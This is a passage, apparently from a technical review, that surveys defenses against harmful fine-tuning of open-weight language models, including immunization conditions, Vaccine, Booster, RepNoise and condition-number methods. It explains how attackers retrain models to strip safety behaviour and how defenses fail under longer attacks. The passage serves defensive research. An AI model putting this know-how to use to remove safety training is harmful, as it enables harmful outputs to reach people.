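An experiment can run for only a finite number of training steps, so it cannot establish strong resistance. Rosati and his co-authors thought that would need a theoretical proof. They also tested their conditions on a simple defense that trained Llama-2-7b-chat to make harmful answers less probable and refusals more probable. GPT-4 rated the original model's answers to harmful questions at an average of 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, and they used this score as the threshold. After harmful training, the defended model still scored 1.22. But the attack lasted only 75 steps, with one pass through 300 examples in batches of four. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* concludes that this was too short to show even weak resistance.

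Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, ran much longer attacks. They applied six defenses to four open models and trained each defended model on harmful answers at three learning rates, for 3,375 steps of eight examples each. That comes to 27,000 examples, counting repeats, or 90 times as many as in the 2024 trial. (Steps alone would understate the difference, because the batches were twice as large.)

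In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. A shorter attack might have made some of these defenses look successful. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that resistance at one attack budget is no evidence of resistance at a larger one, and that most of the defenses delayed the attack but did not prevent it.

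The one clear exception was a defense called VAA, which kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B-β at or below 0.069 at every checkpoint and learning rate. With a threshold of 0.10, this model would have weak resistance against an attacker limited to these runs. The researchers don't know whether it would survive a longer attack. The defended model was also much worse before the attack, answering 42.5% of general test questions correctly, compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr.

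A defender can also build an attack budget into the defense by simulating attacks before release. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that lengthening the simulated attacks from 50 to 300 steps made the model considerably more resistant, but lengthening them further helped less.

### Keeping the model useful

Resistance would be easy to achieve if nothing else mattered, because a model that produces no text never becomes harmful. The stability condition rules this out:

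$$g\left(M_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}}\right) \approx g\left(M^*_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here g measures ability on some reference data, such as a general knowledge test, and the condition compares the original and immunized models before any attack. The immunized model also shouldn't be more biased or easier to jailbreak (get past its refusals with a cleverly written prompt). *Gradient Immunity* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a defense that blocks harmful requests. It reports both the attack success rate and the share of safe requests the model still lets through, since a defense that blocked everything would look perfect on attack success rate alone.

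Stability applies only before the attack, so a model can meet this condition even if the attack leaves it incoherent. In the 2024 trial, the defended model at first refused to explain how to clog someone's toilet. After 25 steps of harmful training it gave no answer, and after 50 it produced a string of disconnected words. Its harmfulness score probably stayed low in part because it could no longer write sentences.

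Rosati and colleagues preferred the term "immunization" to "self-destruction", an earlier name for defenses that make harmful training ruin the model. One reason was that a defender may want the model to keep working after harmful training, but none of their four conditions requires it to. Zloczower and colleagues count self-destruction as a legitimate strategy because the attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defense can succeed by preventing the model from being either.

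### Data the defender has never seen

A defender rarely has the attacker's examples. The generalization condition therefore requires a defense built using only one set of harmful data, D_harm, to resist an attack that uses a non-overlapping set, D′_harm.

For in-domain generalization, the defender and attacker use separate samples of the same kind of harmful data, such as toxic text. For cross-domain generalization, they use different kinds. For example, the defender might use toxic text while the attacker might use answers to harmful questions. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves open how much cross-domain protection is realistic. It suggests starting with an intermediate case, where the defender leaves out one category of harmful question, such as animal abuse, and the attacker trains on that category.

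In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) ran this test on a defense that tries to remove information about harmful text from a model's internal values. They used BeaverTails, a dataset that sorts harmful questions and answers into 14 categories. They left crime out of the defense and then attacked with 1,000 examples about crime. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness reached 0.77 in the undefended model and 0.13 in the defended one. Results were similar for four other omitted categories.

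The protection did not extend to training on toxic text. It also failed against HEX-PHI, another collection of harmful questions, which seems at first to belong to the same domain as BeaverTails. The framework has no formal test for the boundary between domains, so a claim of in-domain generalization may depend on how a dataset divides its examples.

### Why trainability is optional

The last condition concerns people who want to fine-tune the immunized model for harmless purposes. They should get about the same result as with the original, in about the same number of steps:

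$$\min_{\theta} g\left(M^*_{\theta[t_1]}, D_{\text{ok}}\right) \approx \min_{\theta} g\left(M_{\theta[t_2]}, D_{\text{ok}}\right), \qquad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

D_ok is a harmless dataset, and ε is the difference in steps that the defender will tolerate. (The minimum makes sense if g is a loss, but it should be a maximum if g is a score such as accuracy.) A fair test needs a task that the model does badly before training, so that there is room for improvement to compare. Rosati and colleagues used the task of turning sentences about video games into structured data. Training raised the score for word overlap with the correct answers from 0.19 to 0.83 for the undefended model and from 0.20 to 0.83 for the defended one.

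Trainability is optional in the original framework because a model that nobody can retrain is still safe from harmful retraining. The simple defense in the 2024 trial failed on trainability, and this did not count against its resistance. But fine-tuning is a large part of why people download open models. If a defense prevents it, many users with no bad intentions will look for ways to remove the defense, and an attacker could presumably use whatever they find.

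### How the conditions correspond to vaccination

Three of the conditions have fairly close medical counterparts. Resistance corresponds to protection against the disease, stability to the absence of serious side effects, and generalization to cross-protection. Defending against a category of harmful question that was left out of immunization is a little like using cowpox to protect against smallpox. Cross-domain generalization is closer to the way the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis strengthens defenses against unrelated infections.

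Trainability, the condition that an immunized model can still be fine-tuned on harmless tasks, has no counterpart in vaccination. Designers of a measles vaccine don't have to preserve people's ability to learn, because infection and learning are different processes in the body. In a model, harmful and harmless fine-tuning both change the weights by gradient steps and differ only in the data, so a defense that interferes with one can easily interfere with the other.

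The conditions also describe only the result, so a model can count as immunized without having developed resistance through exposure to a weakened threat. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* even suggests cryptographic methods for achieving strong resistance by preventing anyone from modifying the weights without authorization. These methods might satisfy the definition completely, but they work like quarantine, and anyone with the key could still retrain the model.

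### A model that is already safe, and someone to define harm

The framework assumes that the model is safe before immunization. If its harmfulness is already above φ at step 0, the attacker doesn't need to train it. Rosati and colleagues planned to test their defense against training on malicious code, but they dropped the experiment because the chat models they tried already wrote such code without refusing, so there was no safeguard to preserve. Their defense also made models neither more nor less resistant to jailbreaks, so a developer needs other methods to defend against those.

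In the framework, the defender decides what counts as harm by choosing the harmful data, the measure f and the threshold φ. The same weights can therefore count as immunized under one company's standards but not another's. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* acknowledges that any definition of harm is contentious and may favor some groups over others.

The disagreement concerns a kind of model that people already share. In February 2024, Rosati and his co-authors searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face and got 267 results for models with "uncensored" in their names or descriptions. People can use these models to produce illegal content, but also to write fiction and role-play that a safety-trained model might refuse to write. A defense that blocked the training used to make them would affect both uses.

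### Later versions of the conditions

Despite the framework, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, still considered a precise definition of an immunized model to be missing. They proposed one, based on the shape of the loss, for simple linear models. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* still uses the original four conditions.

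The status of trainability has changed most. *Representation Noising*, by Rosati and colleagues, already listed it without calling it optional. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, by Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), includes it in the definition of an immunized model, which is harder to fine-tune toward a target task but keeps its general abilities and its capacity to adapt to harmless tasks.

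*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements: primary utility, harmful inadaptability and benign adaptability. These roughly match stability, resistance and trainability. Generalization is not a separate requirement because harmful inadaptability must hold for any feasible attack, including one with different data. The paper also applies immunization to any ability that a publisher wants to withhold, such as imitating a particular artist's style. It found that existing methods often lost much of their protection when the attack differed from the one the defender had prepared for.

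In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues define safety against retraining as an increase in the number of training steps needed for harmful use, without a loss of the model's original performance. This definition includes weak resistance and stability but not trainability, and their method slows training on all data, including harmless data.

The paper also distinguishes a "safety regime" from a "security regime". In a safety regime, nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the defense, and slowing training can help prevent accidental misuse. In a security regime, attackers have different levels of skill and money. Defenses that only slow training offer limited guarantees against them, because an attacker with enough of both can speed it up again.

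## Training a model to withstand simulated damage to its alignment

Developers can make a model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning by deliberately damaging its safety training in small amounts during the alignment stage. They need to do this only once, however many customers fine-tune the model afterward. The approach began with a method called Vaccine.

### What harmful fine-tuning changes inside a model

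A language model passes text through a stack of layers (Llama-2-7B has 32). Each layer turns the text into new lists of numbers, called hidden embeddings, for the next layer to work on. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, examined how a harmful fine-tuning attack changes these numbers. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B on alignment data, which pairs harmful prompts with safe answers, and then fine-tuned it on user data with different shares of harmful examples. Afterward they ran the same alignment data through both versions of the model, from before and after the user's fine-tuning, and measured the distance between the embeddings:

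$$\text{drift} = \left\| e^{\text{after}} - e^{\text{before}} \right\|_2$$

The embeddings drifted further when the user data contained more harmful examples. Huang and colleagues called this harmful embedding drift and proposed that it causes safety training to break down. If the embeddings move far enough, they may no longer carry the information the model needs to produce its safe answer.

The evidence that embedding drift causes a model to stop giving safe answers is a correlation. In one run, the drift began to climb around step 1,000, and the loss on the safe answers rose from about step 1,500. That order fits the explanation, but any fine-tuning that changes a model's answers has to change its embeddings somewhere, so the drift could also accompany the change in answers without causing it. Vaccine could still work either way, if a model less sensitive to such shifts also keeps giving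 safe answers.

### How Vaccine works

Vaccine looks for weights that keep the loss on safe answers low even when the embeddings shift in the most damaging direction. In simplified notation, the objective is

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\left(x_i, y_i;\, w, \epsilon\right)$$

Each x is a harmful prompt, y is its safe answer, and w is the model's weights. The perturbation ε consists of one shift for each layer's embedding, and the intensity ρ limits the shifts' combined size. The inner maximization finds the shifts that do the most damage, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the safe answer.

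Solving the inner problem exactly would take too long, so Vaccine uses an approximation. For small shifts, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each shift multiplied by the gradient at that layer, written g. This sum is largest when the shifts point along the gradients and use up the whole allowance:

$$\epsilon_l^* = \rho\, \frac{g_l}{\sqrt{\|g_1\|^2 + \dots + \|g_L\|^2}}$$

If a model has two layers with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the intensity is 2, the combined length of the gradients is √(9 + 16) = 5. The first layer's shift is 2 × (3, 0) / 5 = (1.2, 0), and the second layer's is 2 × (0, 4) / 5 = (0, 1.6). The shifts have a combined length of 2, matching the intensity, and the predicted rise in the loss is 1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 = 10. With the same combined length, the predicted rise would be 8 if only the second layer shifted and about 9.9 if both layers shifted equally.

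Each training step has four parts.

1. The software runs a batch of alignment data through the model and works backward from the loss to find the gradient at every layer's embedding.
2. It calculates the shifts from these gradients.
3. It runs the same batch through the model again, this time adding the shifts to the layers' outputs.
4. It works backward from the new loss and updates the weights.

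The software then discards the shifts and calculates new ones at the next step. The finished model runs without any shifts. The second forward and backward pass roughly doubles the training time, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step on Llama-2-7B, and uses very little extra memory.

The mathematics behind Vaccine was not new. In adversarial training, developers slightly alter an image's pixels in the direction that most increases a classifier's error, then train the classifier to label the image correctly anyway. Sharpness-aware minimization similarly perturbs a model's weights, to find solutions that still work when the weights change slightly. Vaccine perturbs the embeddings instead, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge its formal similarity to both methods. They also acknowledge that latent adversarial training, a method by Stephen Casper and colleagues, solves the same min-max problem,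 though it searches for the perturbation in several steps and Vaccine uses only one.

### What Vaccine achieved

The main tests used Llama-2-7B, with smaller comparisons on OPT-2.7B and Vicuna-7B. The researchers safety-trained each model on 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset. Then, acting as a customer, they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples of an ordinary task, usually judging whether a film review is positive, with some harmful examples mixed in. The "harmful score" is the percentage of the model's answers to unseen harmful prompts that an automatic classifier marks as unsafe.

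| Share of harmful examples in the user's data | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score after ordinary safety training | 48.6 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| Harmful score after Vaccine | 42.4 | 42.2 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 56.6 |

The paper claims that Vaccine lowers the harmful score by "up to 9.8%" and task performance by up to 1.8%, both in percentage points. With 5% harmful data, the harmful score was 42.8 with Vaccine and 52.6 without it, a relative reduction of about 19%, while accuracy on the reviews fell from 94.8% to 93.0%. On other tasks, the reduction in the harmful score ranged from 3.4 points for school mathematics to 13.8 for general instructions.

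The two models were already 6.2 points apart when the user's data contained no harmful examples, so most of the 9.8-point gap does not come from resisting harmful data. Raising the harmful share to 5% added 4.0 points to the ordinary model's score and 0.4 to Vaccine's, so Vaccine did resist a light attack. But raising it to 20% added 11.4 points to the ordinary model's score and 14.2 to Vaccine's. Huang and colleagues argue that a provider screening the data could more easily spot that much harmful content.

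Before any user had fine-tuned it, the Vaccine model already gave unsafe answers to 43.8% of the harmful prompts, although the immunization conditions assume a model that is safe to begin with.

A model can also get a low harmful score without refusing harmful requests. A model with no safety training scored 34.2 after fine-tuning on clean film reviews, lower than either safety-trained model, because it had learned to answer in single words. When the researchers asked it how to make counterfeit money, it replied "counterfeit". One of Vaccine's harmless answers treated Russian roulette as a downloadable game and explained how to get it from the developer's website.

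Further tests compared the calculated shifts with random noise. Noise that lowered the harmful score to 37.2 also cut task accuracy to 56.4%. Calculated shifts at an intensity of 10 brought the harmful score to 44.2 but kept accuracy at 89.0%. The direction of the damage therefore matters, at least for keeping the model useful.

The results for a faster variant of Vaccine are harder to interpret. This variant calculates the perturbation only once every set number of steps, and according to the printed algorithm, the steps in between are ordinary training. Perturbing every hundredth step gave a harmful score of 51.0, against 50.4 for full Vaccine and 59.2 for ordinary safety training. Perturbing every 10,000th step still gave 53.2. A training run had about 20,000 steps, so this model would have been perturbed only twice, which seems unlikely to lower the score by six points. Either the code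 kept old perturbations in place for longer than the algorithm implies or the scores vary considerably between runs. The paper gives no error bars, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Perturbing only some layers

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, found that perturbing every layer of a model protects it less than perturbing only some. After an attack with 10% harmful data, Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 14.6 when they perturbed only the first 20 or so layers, compared with 23.75 when they perturbed all 32.

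T-Vaccine uses harmful examples to choose which layers to train. At regular intervals, it runs a batch of harmful prompts with harmful answers through the model and measures the size of the gradient at each layer. A layer's chance of being selected is proportional to the size of its gradient. At each step, T-Vaccine draws eight layers, applies Vaccine's procedure to them and freezes the rest.

The table shows harmful scores for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on film reviews.

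| Share of harmful examples | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.0 | 14.4 | 30.9 | 71.9 | 79.2 |
| Vaccine | 1.2 | 9.2 | 23.8 | 45.7 | 59.9 |
| T-Vaccine | 0.8 | 4.4 | 15.0 | 30.3 | 48.3 |

These results are better evidence for Vaccine than its original tests were. Liu and colleagues used a different version of the alignment data, and their models began with harmful scores of about 1, so the increases in those scores show the effect of the attack. Vaccine reduces the damage at every proportion of harmful data tested, and T-Vaccine reduces it further. With either method, the model still gives many unsafe answers once a fifth of the user's data is harmful.

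T-Vaccine also reduces training memory from 34.25 to 23.45 gigabytes, so a 7-billion-parameter model fits on a consumer graphics card. It is less clear that the harmful examples improve the protection. Perturbing the first 20 layers without any measurement on harmful data scored 14.6, practically the same as T-Vaccine's 15.0. The benefit also depends on the model. With ordinary safety training alone, Qwen2-7B scored 2.6 after the standard attack, which left T-Vaccine almost nothing to improve.

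### Booster simulates the attack itself

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) soon followed *Vaccine* with *Booster*, which gives a different account of why safety training fails. It attributes the failure to "harmful perturbation", meaning a gradient step on harmful data. The paper shows that such steps quickly lower the loss on harmful answers, including ones the model has not seen, while steps on film reviews slightly raise it. This explanation comes close to restating what harmful fine-tuning is, but it gives the defender something specific to reduce, namely how much the model learns from each harmful step.

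Booster therefore needs harmful answers as well as safe ones. Its objective is

$$\min_{w}\ f(w) + \lambda \left( h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right) \right)$$

Here f is the loss on the safe answers and h is the loss on the harmful ones. The expression inside the last h gives the model's weights after one simulated harmful training step of size α. The large bracket is how much this step would lower the harmful loss, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes that drop. If the step would lower the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.6 and λ is 5, the penalty is 2.0. At weights where the step would lower it only from 3.0 to 2.9, the penalty is 0.5.

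An exact update would need second derivatives, which are expensive, so Booster leaves them out:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\nabla f(w) + \lambda\left(\nabla h(w) - \nabla h(w')\right)\right)$$

where w′ is the set of weights after the simulated step. This takes three passes: one on safe data, one on harmful data at the current weights, and one on the same harmful data at w′. The software never keeps the harmful step. In the system test, safety training took 1.86 hours, compared with 1.06 for Vaccine and 0.54 for the ordinary method.

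The update lowers the harmful loss at the current weights and raises it at w′. A Booster model therefore starts out assigning *more* probability to harmful answers than an ordinary safety-trained model, but further harmful training increases that probability only slowly. When α is small, the simulated improvement is about α times the length of the harmful gradient, as Nguyen and colleagues show for an almost identical penalty in their own defense. Booster thus favors weights where that gradient is small.

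Huang and colleagues used 5,000 safe and 5,000 harmful examples to train Llama-2-7B, then attacked it with 1,000 film reviews containing harmful examples. The harmful scores were as follows.

| Share of harmful examples | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 |
| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 |

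Booster was much better than Vaccine here and did not reduce accuracy on the reviews, but its advantage depended on the task. When the user's data was general instructions, which are closer to what people use chatbots for, Booster scored 36.7, compared with 40.7 for ordinary safety training and 43.4 for Vaccine. On school mathematics, Vaccine did better than Booster (3.7 against 6.4).

More data also weakened the protection. When an attacker used 2,500 examples, 250 of them harmful, the scores were 75.3 for ordinary safety training, 73.8 for Vaccine and 50.9 for Booster. Vaccine had lost nearly all its advantage over ordinary safety training.

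Booster can fail badly with the wrong settings. Increasing the simulated step from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the harmful score from 8.3 to 72.4, more than twice the undefended model's score. Using too few harmful examples in the safety training also raised the score, which was 5.1 with 50 examples, 54.0 with 20, and 65.9 with five. Huang and colleagues explain that a handful of examples can't simulate the attack accurately. That would explain a lack of protection, but not why the results were so much worse than with no defense.

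The harmful examples used for defense and attack were different but also came from the same dataset, so the test of generalization that Booster passed was in-domain. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* notes that researchers have not systematically tested Vaccine or Booster against other kinds of harmful data.

### Combining the two

Vaccine perturbs embeddings and Booster perturbs weights, so a developer can use both. The Booster paper includes a test of the combination that used only 500 safe examples. Averaged over five sizes of user dataset, the harmful score was 62.1 for Vaccine, 45.1 for Booster and 41.2 for the two together. The combination helped a little, but its task accuracy was 0.7 points lower than Booster's alone.

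Akram, Yenugu and colleagues returned to the idea in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) with VaccineBooster, a method that performs both procedures within each training step and needs about four passes. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B and then attacked it with 500 examples, all harmful. Before the attack, every version refused all ten test prompts. The table gives the results after the attack. The moderation score comes from OpenAI's content classifier and runs from 0 to 1, where lower is safer.

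| Defense | Moderation score | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine's procedure only | 0.411 | 3 of 10 |
| Booster's procedure only | 0.401 | 5 of 10 |
| VaccineBooster | 0.315 | 2 of 10 |
| VaccineBooster, second run | 0.329 | 4 of 10 |

Akram and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which perturbing the embeddings makes the content of the answers less harmful, while simulating harmful weight updates preserves explicit refusals. They caution that the difference between five refusals and two is not statistically significant (p = 0.35) and that the second run of the same method produced twice as many refusals. The evidence on content is somewhat stronger. Raising the intensity ρ from 0.5 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221, though not steadily. But strengthening Booster's part also lowered the moderation score and did not increase refusals, which doesn't fit their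 interpretation.

The comparison may not have tested either original method fairly. Akram and colleagues set Booster's λ to 0.001, whereas the original Booster experiments normally used 5 and tested no values between 0 and 0.1. At 0.001 the penalty may have been too weak to have much effect, so the "Booster only" model could have been close to an ordinary safety-trained one. The comparison included no undefended model, so there is no way to tell. Akram and colleagues also applied the intensity to each layer separately instead of sharing it among all layers. In the two-layer example, the shifts would be (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a combined length of 2.8 instead of 2. Over 32 layers, it would be about 11.3.

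With all three defenses, the model lost at least half of its refusals after fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, which made up all of the fine-tuning data. This is consistent with the earlier finding that protection shrinks as the harmful share of the data grows. The larger 2024 experiments remain the better guide to how Vaccine and Booster compare.

### What the model is exposed to

A medical vaccine contains some form of the threat, but Vaccine never trains the model on harmful answers, which is the threat here. Its data include harmful prompts, as ordinary safety training data do, but every answer is safe. Vaccine calculates the simulated damage from the model's own gradients.

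Vaccine simulates an effect of the attack, the drift in the model's embeddings, without its cause, as if a doctor prepared patients for influenza by giving them a fever. The method is more like loading a bridge and reinforcing the parts that bend. The name is easier to defend if the drift itself is treated as the threat, because the model is then exposed to a small dose during safety training and a larger one during the attack, and it does drift less than an ordinary model under the same attack. But the simulated shift is the one that most increases the loss on safe answers, and the Vaccine paper doesn't check whether real attacks push the embeddings in a similar direction.

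T-Vaccine does use harmful examples, but only to decide which layers to perturb. The model never trains to resist them.

Booster is considerably closer to vaccination. It uses real harmful examples and weakens the attack by limiting it to a single small step that the software immediately undoes. The model's weights then change in a way that makes the same kind of step less effective, and a real attack later tests the result. The name is misleading in another respect, because a medical booster is a further dose of a vaccine that someone has already had. Booster works without Vaccine, and Huang and colleagues describe the idea behind it as completely different. (Medical names have remained popular: *Antibody* (2026) presents a later defense that also tries to weaken the influence of harmful gradients.)

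Booster still lacks the active response that a vaccine depends on. Its resistance comes from a penalty that the developers wrote into the training objective, and the model has no equivalent of memory cells that multiply when the real threat arrives. Harmful training progresses slowly from the model's starting weights, but each harmful step can move the model away from those weights.

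## Making harmful training slow: noise, condition numbers and flat loss regions

Booster reduces how much a model learns from one simulated harmful step. Other defenses try to slow the whole attack, for example by changing the information that harmful training can reuse or the shape of the loss around the released weights. They aim for weak resistance, which means the attack would take longer than the attacker's budget allows.

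### Replacing harmful information with noise

*Representation Noising* builds on earlier evidence that safety training hides a model's harmful abilities without removing them, so an attacker only has to bring them back. Rosati and colleagues designed the RepNoise method to remove the information underlying those abilities before the developer releases the weights.

They treat fine-tuning as a path through the space of possible weights. An attacker is more likely to complete the path if the harmful loss doesn't have far to fall and the gradients along the way are large. From a simplified model of this process, they derive that the safest starting weights are those whose embeddings carry the least information about harmful text. Their training objective has three terms:

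$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, \ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless text and preserves the model's abilities. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers and has a minus sign, so training raises this loss. The noise term measures, at each layer, how far the embeddings of harmful text are from random noise. The constants α and β set the strength of the last two terms.

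Without the noise term, training could raise the harmful loss mostly by changing the last few layers, and the earlier embeddings would still contain what the model needs to write the harmful answer. Once a layer has turned a text into noise, no later layer can recover the lost information.

The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat by fine-tuning it on harmful questions and answers. The table shows harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The low learning rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the high one is 8 × 10⁻⁵.

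| Defense | Before the attack | 1,000 examples, low rate | 10,000 examples, low rate | 10,000 examples, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine (ρ = 1) | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Most of the defense's protection came from the noise term. Without it, the defense was about as good as Vaccine against the weakest attack and useless against the others.

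RepNoise also did well on stability, with no score falling by more than 0.02 across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, ethics and bias. The defended model could still be trained on all five harmless tasks, although such training may weaken the defense. After training on one of these tasks, the model reached a harmfulness of 0.27 under the weakest attack, compared with 0.08 without that training. RepNoise was weakest at generalizing to other harmful datasets.

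Further experiments suggest that RepNoise has to change the early layers to work. It gave no protection when the researchers froze the first ten or so layers while applying it, but freezing layers 20 to 31 hardly mattered. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to detect harmful inputs from a model's embeddings. The classifier was less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original, and a harmful fine-tuning attack did not restore its accuracy. This is only indirect evidence that RepNoise removes information, because the information that identifies a question as harmful is different from the information needed to answer it.

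The original results probably overstate the protection. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Rosati's team prepared overlapping datasets for defense, attack and evaluation, and that the Booster experiments used the same datasets. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and different co-authors tested RepNoise on hazardous biology knowledge. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the defended Llama-3.1-8B took 40 steps to reach 60% accuracy, compared with 30 for an undefended one.

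### Immunized image generators

While Rosati and his co-authors were defining immunization for language models, Amber Yijia Zheng and Raymond Yeh proposed "model immunization" for models that generate images from text. Zheng and colleagues describe the 2024 method, IMMA, as having two nested parts. The inner part simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model on a harmful concept. The outer part changes the released weights so that this fine-tuning produces the worst possible result. To measure success, they compared the quality of images from protected and unprotected models after the same number of fine-tuning steps.

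Rosati and colleagues later tested IMMA on a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion from which another method had erased nudity. A detector found 59 instances of nudity in its images before any attack. Retraining raised this number to 311 without IMMA and to about 128 with it. IMMA gave less protection against imitation of van Gogh's style, which the model relearned within ten passes through the training images.

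IMMA showed that immunization could work to some extent, but it didn't explain when or why. To address this, Zheng, Yeh and two colleagues turned to the condition number.

### Why the condition number governs speed

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and its loss is

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1000x^2 + y^2\right)$$

The loss forms a long, narrow valley with its lowest point at x = y = 0, very steep in the x direction and almost flat in the y direction. With a learning rate of 0.001, gradient descent corrects x in a single step but reduces y by only 0.1% per step. A much higher learning rate would speed up y, but above 0.002 each step overshoots in x by more than the last, and training fails. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate, which keeps progress in the flat direction slow.

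The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature. Its singular values give the curvature in different directions, here 1,000 and 1. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

For a bowl-shaped (strongly convex) loss, gradient descent with a suitable fixed step size satisfies

$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|w_0 - w^*\|^2$$

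where w₀ is the starting point, w* is the best solution and w_t is the position after t steps. The squared distance to the solution is the error. With κ = 10, the bound shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, so after 100 steps the error is at most about 0.00003 of its starting value. With κ = 1,000, the factor is 0.999, and after 100 steps the bound has fallen only to about 0.90. It would take about 10,500 steps to reach 0.00003.

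### Badly conditioned for one task, well conditioned for another

Zheng and colleagues want a model with a high condition number for the harmful task and a low one for other tasks. They analyze a simple case, in which an attacker keeps the model's feature extractor fixed and trains only a new final classifier on top of it. (The feature extractor turns an input into the numbers that the classifier uses.) If the extractor is a matrix θ, and K is the covariance matrix of a task's input data, the Hessian for that task is

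$$H(\theta) = \theta^{\top} K \theta$$

The same θ appears in the Hessian for every task, so the defender can treat tasks differently only if their data differ. In an invented example with two input features, the harmful task's Hessian has singular values of 4 for the first feature and 1 for the second, and the harmless task's has 1 and 4. Both tasks start with a condition number of 4. If θ doubles the first feature, that feature's singular value grows fourfold in both tasks. The harmful task then has 16 and 1, which raises its condition number to 16, while the harmless task has 4 and 4, which lowers its condition number to 1. If both tasks had started with 4 and 1, any stretching would have changed their condition numbers equally.

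By their definition, an immunized model makes the harmful task much worse conditioned than it would be on the raw inputs, makes the other task no worse conditioned, and still performs well on that other task. To find such a model, they add two penalties to ordinary training, which can be written as

$$R_{\text{well}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{\max}^2 - \overline{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad R_{\text{ill}} = \frac{2}{\overline{\sigma^2} - \sigma_{\min}^2}$$

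The bar denotes the average of the squared singular values. R_well applies to the harmless task and reaches zero when all its singular values are equal. R_ill applies to the harmful task and falls as the smallest singular value drops further below the rest. In the example, doubling the first feature lowers R_well from 3.75 to 0 and R_ill from about 0.27 to 0.016. The paper proves that a small enough step on R_well alone lowers the harmless task's condition number, and that a small enough step on R_ill alone raises the harmful task's. There is no such proof for training that combines both penalties with the ordinary loss.

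The experiments used harmless tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones. In one experiment, the "harmful" task was predicting a house's sale price, and the other task was predicting its lot size. The method raised the harmful task's condition number about 19-fold and cut the other's to about a twentieth. IMMA, adapted to the same problem, raised both condition numbers, by factors of 7.1 and 3.5.

Results on larger image classifiers were mixed. The researchers treated recognizing car models as the harmful task in two networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection. In a vision transformer, the condition number for cars rose 7.9-fold, and accuracy on ImageNet improved slightly, from 81.8% to 82.8%. In ResNet18, an older design, the condition number rose only 2.4-fold, and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. The number of steps in the bound grows roughly in proportion to κ, so a 2.4-fold increase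 would not delay an attacker for long.

Rosati and colleagues use curvature differently, by making the loss so steep in some directions that ordinary training steps overshoot. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a very large number and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. The model's scores on general tests change by at most one point. With a multiplier of 10,000, training Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology ruined the model at all five learning rates they tried.

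### Why a high condition number may not be enough

The upper bound on the error describes the slowest progress gradient descent can make, and actual progress may be much faster. In the valley example, an attacker who starts with y at zero reaches the lowest point in one step, even though κ is 1,000.

Nguyen and colleagues raise this objection and derive a lower limit. Write G_t for the gap between the harmful loss after t steps and its lowest possible value. For κ above 2 and a learning rate η between 1/(κσ_max) and 2/σ_max, their result is

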